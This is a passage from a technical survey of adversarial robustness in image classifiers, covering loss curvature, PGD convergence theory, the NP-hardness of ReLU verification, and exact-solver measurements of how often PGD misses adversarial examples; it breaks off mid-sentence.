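Qin and colleagues estimated γ on CIFAR-10 training images at ε = 8/255, using a 50-step gradient search. They compared wide residual networks adversarially trained with different numbers of PGD steps.

| PGD steps in training | Estimated γ | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 45.91% |
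| 8 | about 0.1 | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 46.14% |

If γ is 10, the bound allows the FGSM loss to be as much as 20 below the worst-case loss, which is too loose to be useful. If γ is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2, so an image with an FGSM loss below 0.49 would have a worst-case loss below ln 2, and the ball would contain no adversarial example. That conclusion requires the true γ for that image, but the search gives only a lower bound on γ.

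A small γ also means that weak attacks raise the loss nearly as much as strong ones. Qin and colleagues trained networks to have a small γ, and accuracy fell from 54.2% under the weakest attack they tested to 51.1% under the strongest. For an adversarially trained network of the same design, it fell from 56.8% to 48.8%. The larger drop could mean that this network's loss is less linear, but the strong attacks also maximised differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy, and γ describes only the cross-entropy.

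Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured curvature directly. They started with a residual network trained normally on CIFAR-10, trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial images, and estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 random test images before and after the extra training. It greatly reduced the curvature. In both networks only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, so the loss curved strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the others.

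The difference between attacks also became much smaller as curvature fell. At ε = 4/255, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it classified 61.0% correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that effective attacks are easier to find on the more robust network, where simple methods do almost as much damage as complex ones.

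They then trained networks to have low curvature without using adversarial images. At ε = 8/255, a wide residual network trained this way kept 41.4% accuracy under 20 PGD steps and 41.1% under both 40 and 100 steps. The extra steps barely strengthened the attack, as expected for a nearly linear loss.

They also related curvature to the size of the smallest successful change. Suppose that the loss is exactly quadratic, that it must rise by c before the network errs, and that ν ≥ 0 is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Any successful change then has an ℓ2 length of at least

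$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right).$$

For a gradient of length 1 and c = 0.5, this limit is 0.50 when the curvature ν is close to zero and 0.31 when ν = 4. Upward curvature helps the attacker because the loss then rises faster than the gradient at the original image predicts.

These eigenvalues describe the loss near the original image, but the bound above needs a limit on curvature throughout the ball. Curvature is also hard to measure in networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t), because their logits bend only at kinks and have a second derivative of zero everywhere else. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared gradients at points a small but finite distance apart, to capture the effect of kinks between them.

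### When repeated steps lead to the worst case

What matters for an iterative attack is how much the gradient turns within the ball. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) makes this precise for an ℓ2 ball, the set of changes whose ℓ2 length is at most ε, under the assumption that the loss is locally convex. The best change then lies on the surface of the ball and points in the direction of the gradient at the perturbed image:

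$$\delta^* = F(\delta^*), \qquad F(\delta) = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L(x+\delta)}{\lVert\nabla L(x+\delta)\rVert_2}.$$

An attacker can look for δ* by applying F repeatedly, starting from δ = 0. The first application is the ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM. The paper's condition for convergence is K < 1, where

$$K = \frac{2\varepsilon\,\lVert\text{Hessian}\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

A small budget, low curvature and a large gradient all help PGD come close to the worst case. If F shrinks the distance between any two points of the ball to at most K times what it was, with K < 1, then F has only one fixed point. The worst case is a fixed point, so iterating F converges to it from any start. The paper states its inequality only for the distance from δ = 0, which is weaker than requiring it for all pairs.

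Networks with random weights satisfy such conditions almost automatically. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1\cdot x) + \dots + a_k\,\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

with random weight vectors w_i of length about 1, random signs a_i and an input x of length √d. The sign of f gives the class. For smooth ψ, they showed that with high probability the output and the length of its gradient are both of constant order, while the curvature is only about 1/√d. The output therefore has to change by only a constant amount, and over the distance needed for that the gradient hardly turns. One step along the gradient flips the sign. The step is about √d times shorter than the input.

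They proved the same for ReLU units, if the number of units k is somewhat larger than d but not exponentially large. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the two-layer result to a wider class of units. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one step suffices, with probability at least 0.95, in random convolutional networks with smooth units and a fixed number of layers. They also argue that a much shorter change would not be enough, since even a random linear classifier needs a change of about this length.

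For a CIFAR-10 image with every pixel at 0.5, the length divided by √d is 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly, moves each pixel by about 2.3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is larger, although the theorems don't specify their constant factors.

Near-linearity thus appears both in random networks, which are very easy to fool, and in adversarially trained ones, which are much harder to fool. They differ in the size of the gradient relative to the margin, which determines how bad the worst case is. Linearity determines whether a gradient attack finds that worst case. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can produce networks that resist one-step attacks but not multi-step ones, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

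### A convergence theorem for PGD

The random-network results are about whether an attack flips the class. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, instead studied whether projected gradient ascent reaches a local maximum and how fast. Their theorem requires a setting quite different from that of the MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

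| | Theorem of Deng and colleagues | MNIST experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers, softplus units ln(1 + e^t), one output | Convolutional network, ten logits |
| Weights | Random, as before training | Trained |
| Width | At least of order d^(5/2) hidden units | 32 filters in the first layer |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Prediction error | Between two positive constants throughout the ball | Training pushes it towards zero |
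| Ball | ℓ2, radius below order 1/(log width)² | Box, ε = 0.3 |
| Step | Proportional to the gradient, and very small | Fixed size, along the gradient's sign |
| Start | Uniformly random in the ball | Uniformly random in the ball |

Under these assumptions, ascent with step size η will, with high probability, get within a distance of order √η of a local maximum on the surface of the ball in at most about 1/η² steps. The step size must be below ε² and below order 1/(log width)². If the constant factors are 1, a width of order d^(5/2) means about 17 million hidden units for MNIST. With ε = 0.1, η must then be below 0.01, which puts the limit on the number of steps above 10,000.

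The proof follows the path of the attack. Inside the ball the gradient never vanishes, so each step raises the loss until the path reaches the surface. On the surface, the attack can stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to it. Deng and colleagues show that such points are maxima or minima, not saddle points, and that a path from a random start does not get stuck near a minimum. Once the path is close to a maximum, it converges by standard arguments.

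The theorem does not guarantee that this maximum is the highest. A second result shows that below a still smaller threshold on ε, the ball's surface has, with high probability, only one local maximum, which is therefore the global one. This again follows from near-linearity, because the gradients at all points of the ball become almost parallel as ε shrinks. Each maximum on the surface lies in the direction of its own gradient from the center, so the maxima move closer together until only one is left.

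Deng and colleagues conclude that a smaller input scale makes the maxima more concentrated, and suggest that this partly explains why Mądry and colleagues found such similar losses. They fix the ratio of ε to the average size of the inputs, so scaling down the images also shrinks ε. Their argument assumes that the weights are drawn from the same distribution whatever the input scale. In a trained network, dividing all pixel values by ten and multiplying the first layer's weights by ten would leave the outputs and therefore the landscape unchanged.

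Their experiments agree with the theory for untrained networks. On simulated two-dimensional inputs at a scale of 0.01, the loss had a single maximum even when the budget was ten times the size of the input. At larger scales, the loss had many maxima unless the budget was much smaller relative to the input. On MNIST, with a convolutional network, they started the attack near minima of the loss and recorded how fast it climbed away from them. The attack escaped easily at an input scale of 0.1, but at the largest scale it had difficulty escaping even with a budget of one-thousandth of the input's size.

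They also repeated the MNIST test during adversarial training. Escape was still easy after a few epochs and became significantly harder after many. Robustness tests use fully trained networks, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Where maxima lie in a ReLU network

A ReLU network is piecewise linear whether its weights are trained or random. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. The images that produce the same on-off pattern form a linear region, within which the whole network is one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) writes this map as a product of the layers' weight matrices, with zeros in the rows of the units that are off.

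Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and a convex function of an affine map is convex, so the loss is convex in the pixels within each linear region. *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (2016) proves this for any network made of piecewise affine layers followed by a convex loss, including those with max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values).

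Within a linear region of the network, the loss is convex, so it cannot have a strict local maximum at a point from which we can move both ways along some line. The loss would be at least as high on one side. A strict local maximum must therefore be a corner of the region, where d independent limits meet, with d the number of input dimensions. Each limit is either a pixel at the end of its interval or a unit exactly at the switch between on and off. If 50 pixels at a strict local maximum lie strictly inside their intervals, at least 50 units must be at their switching points. If no unit is, the maximum is a corner of the perturbation ball.

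The exception is a flat stretch, where the network's output doesn't depend on a pixel. The loss then stays constant as that pixel changes, so a range of values can be equally good. The highest loss in the ball still occurs at one of the corners just described, though it may occur elsewhere too.

This fits PGD's behaviour fairly well, since its pixels either end at their limits or move back and forth, in this case across a kink. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that strong PGD attacks may need up to thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately, and uses PGD's behaviour under a fixed step size to skip many of them.

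Convexity within each linear region would explain the convex dip that Mądry and colleagues saw along the line between two endpoints if both endpoints lay in the same region. Distant endpoints almost certainly don't, and the slope of the loss can drop abruptly where the line crosses from one region to the next. For example, two ReLU units are enough to make a logit difference of 2 − |t|, which is affine on either side of t = 0 and has a peak there. The line between two maxima could therefore pass over a third, higher one without violating convexity in any region. If both endpoints are strict local maxima, the loss must dip next to each of them, but the single convex dip along the whole line is an empirical finding about those networks.

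### Testing whether an endpoint is stationary

Theorems about local maxima apply to an experiment only if PGD has reached one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a test for this, which they call the first-order stationary condition. At the current point x^k, with gradient g, it is the largest further rise that the straight-line estimate predicts within the ball:

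$$c(x^k) = \max_{x' \in S_x}\,(x'-x^k)\cdot g = \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1 - (x^k-x)\cdot g,$$

where S_x is the set of allowed images. Each pixel contributes the absolute value of its gradient times its distance from the limit towards which the gradient points. This stationarity gap is zero when every pixel is either at that limit or has a gradient of zero.

The formula on the right ignores the range of valid pixel values, which matters on MNIST. In the three-pixel example from the background section, the values after the projection were 0.00, 0.80 and 0.90. If the gradients are still −0.40, 2.10 and 0.03, only the third pixel can still be changed to increase the loss. It can be raised by 0.1, so the true gap is 0.003. The formula gives 0.13, mostly because it allows the blank first pixel to drop to −0.3.

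On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ran 10-step PGD against an adversarially trained eight-layer network and sorted the perturbed test images into 20 groups by their gap, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with a smaller gap had higher average loss and lower accuracy. For 20 random images, the gap fell steadily towards zero over the steps, while the losses levelled off at very different values. Wang and colleagues regard the gap as a more consistent measure of an attack's strength than the loss. But the worst-case loss differs from image to image, so the losses should differ even if every run reaches the worst case.

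Wang and colleagues also used the gap to measure how often PGD stops short during training. Late in ordinary adversarial training, fewer than 30% of the perturbed training images had a gap between 0 and 0.1. They then used the gap to control training, with weak perturbations early and nearly stationary ones later. With this schedule, the share rose above 40%, and a wide residual network reached 48.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

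Whether a small gap means PGD is close to the worst case depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss were concave throughout the ball, it would lie below its straight-line estimate from any point, and PGD's shortfall could be no larger than the gap. In a ReLU network, the loss is convex within each region and lies above that estimate there. If the whole ball were one region, the loss could rise by at least the gap, and possibly by much more. Wang and colleagues also prove that their training method converges, but they assume the loss is strongly concave in the image, an assumption that a ReLU network with cross-entropy cannot satisfy.

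A large gap shows that PGD has not converged, but PGD can fail in other ways even when the gap is zero. In the 784-coordinate function of the previous section, every endpoint has a gap of zero but lies about a quarter below the global maximum. When a very confident network's gradient rounds to zero, the gap is already zero at PGD's starting point.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives a related bound on how much each PGD step can raise the loss. If the loss is smooth with curvature at most M, a step of length at most α from a point with gradient g raises the loss by at most α‖g‖₂ + Mα²/2. When gradients and curvature are both small along PGD's path, a run with a fixed number of steps can therefore raise the loss only slightly, even if the loss is much higher elsewhere in the ball.

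### Why no guarantee can cover every network

Almost certainly, no algorithm can find the worst case quickly for every ReLU network. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Deciding whether the ball contains an adversarial example is a problem of this type. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves them all in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

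The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Each variable becomes an input of the network. Each clause becomes the expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1+q_2+q_3)\big),$$

where each q is 1 if that part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The expression is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. Further ReLU units deal with inputs between 0 and 1. A fast method for finding the right input to any such network would therefore solve any such puzzle.

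*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows how the difficulty relates to linear regions. Fixing which ReLU units are on leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, but n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

Verification is hard even for small networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is hard for networks with two layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for narrow networks. Its construction encodes all the variables of a puzzle in the base-4 digits of a single input number, so high input dimension is not the only source of difficulty.

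PGD with a polynomial number of steps and restarts runs in polynomial time, so it must miss adversarial examples in some networks unless, contrary to common belief, randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The hardness proofs use specially constructed networks, so they don't show how often PGD fails on networks trained on digits or photographs. For some small trained networks, complete verifiers can determine exactly whether adversarial examples exist.

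Hardness also does not prevent PGD from getting close to the maximum. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness problems for box-shaped balls are equally hard. It uses a network whose highest output is n if the puzzle has a solution and at most n − 1 otherwise, where n grows with the size of the puzzle. A search that reaches n − 1 is within a fraction 1/n of the highest possible output, but that result doesn't settle whether the puzzle has a solution.

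## What exact solvers show about PGD's misses

For a small trained ReLU network, a complete verifier can often determine whether an image has an adversarial example within the perturbation ball. Running PGD on the same images then shows how often it fails to find one that exists. In published comparisons, gradient attacks failed on between 0% and 43% of the images that had adversarial examples. Much of that variation seems to come from how thoroughly the attacks searched.

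### How a solver decides

Apart from the ReLU units, these networks consist of linear steps, which optimisation software handles well. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the ReLU units exactly. Let t be a unit's input, y = max(0, t) its output, and l and u limits on t that hold throughout the ball. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and y = t. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

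$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge t,\qquad y \le u\,a,\qquad y \le t - l(1-a).$$

The value of a selects one of the unit's two linear pieces. Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0 and t to be at most 0, while a = 1 forces y to equal t and t to be at least 0. The perturbation ball adds two linear limits per pixel, and the misclassification constraint requires some wrong logit to exceed the true one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the ball contains no adversarial example.

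Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, illustrate the encoding with a unit whose input is t = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both pixels range from 0 to 1. The limits are then l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. To see a whole proof, put this unit into an invented two-class network with margin loss

$$m = 4y - 2x_1 - 0.5.$$

The original image is (0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.5, so the ball is the whole square. The network classifies the original image correctly, with m = −1.5.

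The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, because the problem is then a linear program and easy to solve. This relaxation allows the point x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, a = 0.5, y = 0.25, where m = 0.5. The real unit outputs 0 there, since t = −0.5, so the apparent error is an artefact. But the solver cannot yet rule out a real error, so it branches on a:

- With a = 0, the margin is −2x₁ − 0.5, which is at most −0.5.
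- With a = 1, the margin is 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6.5, which is also at most −0.5.

Neither branch reaches zero, so the image is safe.

An extra inequality can sometimes replace the branching. Every real output of this unit satisfies y ≤ 0.5x₁, which the artefact violates. With that inequality, 4y is at most 2x₁ and the relaxation alone proves m ≤ −0.5. Anderson and colleagues derive the strongest such inequalities for a single ReLU unit and report that adding some of them can speed up verification on MNIST by orders of magnitude.

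If the weight on y rises from 4 to 6, the first branch stays the same, but the margin in the second becomes 4x₁ + 6x₂ − 9.5, which reaches 0.5 at (1, 1). The solver returns that point as an adversarial example. PGD with small steps finds it only from a start where the unit is on. Where the unit is off, y contributes nothing to the gradient, so PGD lowers x₁ to 0 and stops at m = −0.5. The unit is on in one-eighth of the square, so a single random start misses the error seven times out of eight.

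With n unstable units, the solver may have to check up to 2ⁿ combinations, so solve time depends far more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLU units each. The one from certified training, which minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, averaged 121 unstable units per image, and their solver took 3.5 seconds per image. The adversarially trained one averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. Tight limits l and u also make the solver much faster. When it computed them over all possible images instead of just the perturbation ball, the time for the certified network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

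### Distance to the nearest adversarial example

An early comparison with exact answers measured distance instead of counting missed images. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They trained a fully connected MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy, and an adversarially trained version of it. Ten test images with nine wrong classes each gave 90 cases per network.

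For each case they first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty for not yet reaching the chosen class. They then used the complete verifier Reluplex to check whether a smaller change would also work, and repeated the check in a binary search until they knew the smallest change to within 0.001. If the attack's change is 0.211, the search takes about eight checks.

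When changes were measured by their largest pixel difference, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the standard network. In these cases, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible changes averaged 0.038. On the adversarially trained network, it finished 81 cases, with averages of 0.211 and 0.193. On both networks, the smallest possible changes were on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's.

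Many gaps were much larger than the average. In many cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% below the attack's, and for one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network the gaps ranged from 21% to 47% across target classes. Carlini and colleagues traced the most extreme gaps to descent that first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and ended in a worse local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much, but after a small step from the original image towards the solver's answer, descent converged to that answer.

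They read the 12% average as support for Mądry and colleagues' hypothesis that first-order attacks are "universal", and as a reason to use them in adversarial training. The average does suggest that no attack could have done much better in most of these cases. Where the gaps were large, however, a gradient method found a much closer adversarial example once it had a better start. Whether that contradicts the hypothesis depends on whether an attacker could find such a start without a solver. Random steps were not enough, much as random starts fail on the 784-coordinate function described earlier.

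The evidence also comes from only ten images, and the finished cases on the standard network were not typical, since the attack's average change was 0.042 in those cases but 0.063 over all 90. For an unfinished case, Reluplex supplied only the smallest change found so far, so the gap could be larger than measured. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change, while PGD looks for a high loss within a fixed limit on the change. The two searches are related, because an attack that stops at 0.211 when 0.193 would suffice misses the adversarial example at any limit in between.

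On 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, while the attack's changes remained about 12% larger than the smallest. So on this network adversarial training pushed adversarial examples further away rather than just hiding them from one attack. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example moved closer, by 12.8% on average.

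### How many vulnerable images PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues instead aimed to measure exact robust accuracy. They ran their solver on entire test sets, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Most of their networks were trained with certified training, which uses a proven bound in place of an attack. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) introduced the method used to train most of the networks in the table.

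The last column, computed from the others, is the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly without an attack but an allowed change can fool it. In the first row, 4.38 − 1.89 = 2.49% of test images are vulnerable. PGD missed 4.38 − 4.11 = 0.27% of test images, or about one in nine of the vulnerable ones. A range means that the solver ran out of time on some images.

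| Network | ε | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, small certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, small certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, small certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| MNIST, large certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 7–8% |
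| MNIST, large certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, small certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, certified residual | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD overstated the robust accuracy of the small certified MNIST network by only 0.27 points. At ε = 0.4, the overstatement was almost 10 points (60.8% instead of 51.0%). Each ε has a separately trained network, so the trend combines the effects of a larger perturbation ball and of training against it.

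Among the networks trained on PGD's adversarial examples, the solver determined whether every image was vulnerable for only one, a fully connected network with two layers of 200 units. PGD missed 12% of that network's vulnerable images, about the same share as on the certified network at that budget. An adversarially trained convolutional network had an error of 4.10% under PGD, while its exact error is between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD could have missed between 3% and 50% of this network's vulnerable images.

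Tjeng and colleagues call the PGD attack in this comparison a strong first-order attack but don't say how many restarts it used for these errors. The 4.11% is the same PGD error that *Provable defenses* reported for this network about a year before its exact error was known. The miss rates therefore describe one version of PGD, and more restarts might have lowered them.

A complete solver with a time limit isn't necessarily a better attack than PGD either. On the first network in the table, Tjeng and colleagues replaced their commercial optimiser with the open-source program GLPK and could only place the error between 3.50% and 7.30%, so before time ran out GLPK had found fewer adversarial examples than PGD.

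### Why misses cluster near the budget

Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD, run from a single random start, found adversarial examples for vulnerable images on the four small certified MNIST networks. PGD was very successful when an image's minimal distortion, the smallest budget at which an adversarial example exists, was far below ε, but its success rate fell steeply as the minimal distortion approached ε.

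The proposed explanation is that PGD's success depends on the size of basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which it reaches an adversarial example. If an adversarial example exists close to the original image, adversarial examples probably fill more of the ball, so more random starts lead to one. If the nearest one lies just inside the limit, PGD can reach it from fewer starting points. At the same minimal distortion, PGD also did better against networks trained for a smaller budget, as long as the distortion was well below that budget. Distance alone therefore does not determine the size of a basin.

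The share of the ball that adversarial examples fill doesn't determine how often PGD finds them from a random start. For a linear classifier with two classes, they may fill only a tiny corner of the ball, yet PGD reaches that corner from every starting point. Kinks in the loss surface can keep PGD from reaching them from some starting points. In the two-pixel network with weight 6, adversarial examples fill 0.5% of the square, and their basin, the set of starting points from which PGD reaches them, covers 12.5%. Their minimal distortion is 0.45, close to the budget of 0.5. If the budget rises to 0.7 and the inputs may leave the range from 0 to 1, the minimal distortion stays at 0.45, but the basin grows to 21% of the larger ball.

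The height of the maximum is a second reason for the clustering. The margin loss reaches zero at the minimal distortion. If the budget is only slightly larger, the loss usually can't rise much above zero, so the worst case is barely an error. PGD can then miss that error by stopping only slightly below the maximum, so a high miss rate is compatible with the narrow histograms of Mądry and colleagues.

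Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit the pattern by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget. The network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable.

### What a miss implies about the loss

A solver that only determines whether an adversarial example exists can show that PGD missed one, but not how far PGD's loss fell below the worst case. When PGD misses an adversarial example, its endpoint is correctly classified and has a cross-entropy of at most ln 10, while the worst-case loss is at least ln 2. These ranges overlap, so a miss alone doesn't imply any minimum gap between the two losses.

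Mixed-integer linear programming needs a linear objective, so it cannot directly maximise the cross-entropy, which is a curved function of the logits. A solver can instead maximise each of the nine differences between a wrong logit and the true one, and the largest of these maxima is the exact worst-case margin. If that margin is 0.5, the worst-case cross-entropy is between 0.97 and 2.76, by the inequality from the background section.

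*Provable defenses* bounds the worst-case loss from above in a similar way. It computes an upper limit for each of the nine differences and puts all nine into the cross-entropy at once. The result can exceed the true maximum even if every limit is exact, because the nine wrong logits usually peak at different images in the ball.

### Branch and bound against stronger attacks

General-purpose solvers become too slow as networks grow. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes branch and bound as the state of the art in verification. The method starts with a fast approximate verifier and splits the problem only where the approximation is inconclusive, as in the two-pixel example. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that, unlike the mixed-integer encoding, branch and bound also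 works for networks that are not piecewise linear, given a suitable bound. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) combines the splitting with extra inequalities inferred during the search.

The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces most of the linear programs with bound propagation. It bounds each unstable unit with linear functions and passes these bounds through the network layer by layer, which a GPU can do for thousands of branches at once. If the resulting upper bound on the margin loss is below zero, the branch contains no adversarial example and the verifier drops it.

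Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, used this verifier to examine what much stronger attacks still miss. They attacked all 10,000 test images of each dataset with two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Then they ran α,β-CROWN on the images that survived. They counted an image as a hard instance if the attacks could not break it and the verifier could not prove it safe. On six of the eight networks, they then ran a new attack, BaB-Attack, on the hard instances.

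The last column again gives a range computed from the other columns. The lower end includes only the adversarial examples that BaB-Attack found, and the upper end is the value if every hard instance is vulnerable.

| Network | ε | Broken by the standard attacks | Hard instances | Of these, broken by BaB-Attack | Vulnerable images missed by the standard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 1.3–2.9% |
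| MNIST B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 | 1.4–21% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 0.2–8% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 0.1–14% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 | 0.3–31% |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 | 0.6–22% |
| CIFAR-10 G | 2/255 | 1,071 | 0 | not needed | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 H | 8/255 | 463 | 1 | not run | 0–0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues took networks G and H from the study by Tjeng and colleagues, so the results can be compared directly with the earlier ones. The networks' budgets and accuracies without an attack match those of the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table of exact errors. On G, the earlier PGD attack broke about 909 images. The stronger attacks broke 1,071, and the verifier proved every other correctly classified image safe. On H, the earlier attack broke about 359 images and the stronger attacks broke 463, with one image undecided. The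 misses on these two networks therefore came almost entirely from a weak attack, not from adversarial examples that standard methods can't find.

The implications for the first-order conjecture are less clear. If the improvement came from the 500 restarts, then PGD as Mądry and colleagues defined it was good enough, and the earlier study used too few restarts. But the stronger attacks also used different losses, a different step rule and different starting points, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much each change contributed on G and H.

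Networks A to F were adversarially trained, which makes the proofs much harder. The most informative result is for network A, where the attacks failed on 8,218 images and the exact number of robust images is between 8,171 and 8,198. The attacks therefore overstated robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At the same ε = 0.3, the earlier PGD attack missed a fifth to a third of the vulnerable images on certified networks. The networks differ too, so the change of attack may not account for the whole improvement.

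BaB-Attack searches over which units are on or off, rather than over images. One part starts with the whole perturbation ball, fixes a few units at a time and favours the branches with the highest upper bound on the margin loss. Another starts from near misses, which are images that PGD and other searches have brought close to an error. It fixes the units that are in the same state for most of these images and uses a solver to find the best combination of the rest. Running PGD again from the near misses did not help, because earlier attacks had already optimised them.

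On network B, the search from the whole ball broke 6 hard instances alone and 31 when combined with the search around near misses. This suggests that many of the missed adversarial examples differed from PGD's near misses in only some of the units, and that PGD had come fairly close but could not cross the kinks that separated it from an error. But on network A, the search from the whole ball alone found 16 of the 20.

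Six other attacks, most of them based on gradients, broke very few of the hard instances. Square Attack, a gradient-free random search, did best, breaking four on A and three on B. On the four networks for which Zhang and colleagues plotted the margins, BaB-Attack came closer to an error than PGD or AutoAttack even on images that no attack could break. PGD therefore missed the worst-case margin even on some images where it may well be right that no adversarial example exists.

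### The gap between attack and proof

The upper ends of those ranges are pessimistic, since a hard instance may be safe. On network F, the attacks showed that robust accuracy was at most 21.1%, while the verifier proved only 9.0%. BaB-Attack lowered that upper bound to 20.8%, still about 12 points above the proven figure.

Where exact answers exist, the gap between PGD's error and the proven upper bound usually came more from loose proofs than from PGD's misses. For the first network in the table of exact errors, PGD gave an error of 4.11% and the best earlier proof gave an upper bound of 5.82%. The exact error was 4.38%, so PGD's misses accounted for only 16% of the gap. On the other four networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved completely, that share was between 11% and 42%, and it was highest at ε = 0.4. These networks are small, and a different verifier would change the share, so these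 results don't give an estimate for network F.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also shows how loose the proofs can be, this time for attackers with a limit on the ℓ2 length of the whole change. Branch-and-bound verifiers typically weaken as the budget grows, because more units become unstable and the bounds on them become looser. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, combining branch and bound with a tighter way of tracking the possible inputs to each layer improved verified accuracy by 27% to 63.5% over earlier methods. Each newly verified image has no adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that failed on it had not missed one. The result does not carry over to the box-shaped ℓ∞ ball, for which bound propagation already worked much better.

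Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, address the other weakness of exact comparisons, the lack of a measured shortfall. Their verifier encloses the worst-case margin between two limits and narrows the interval until it is smaller than a chosen tolerance. One limit comes from bound propagation. For the other, they write each unstable unit's input as a difference of two non-negative numbers,

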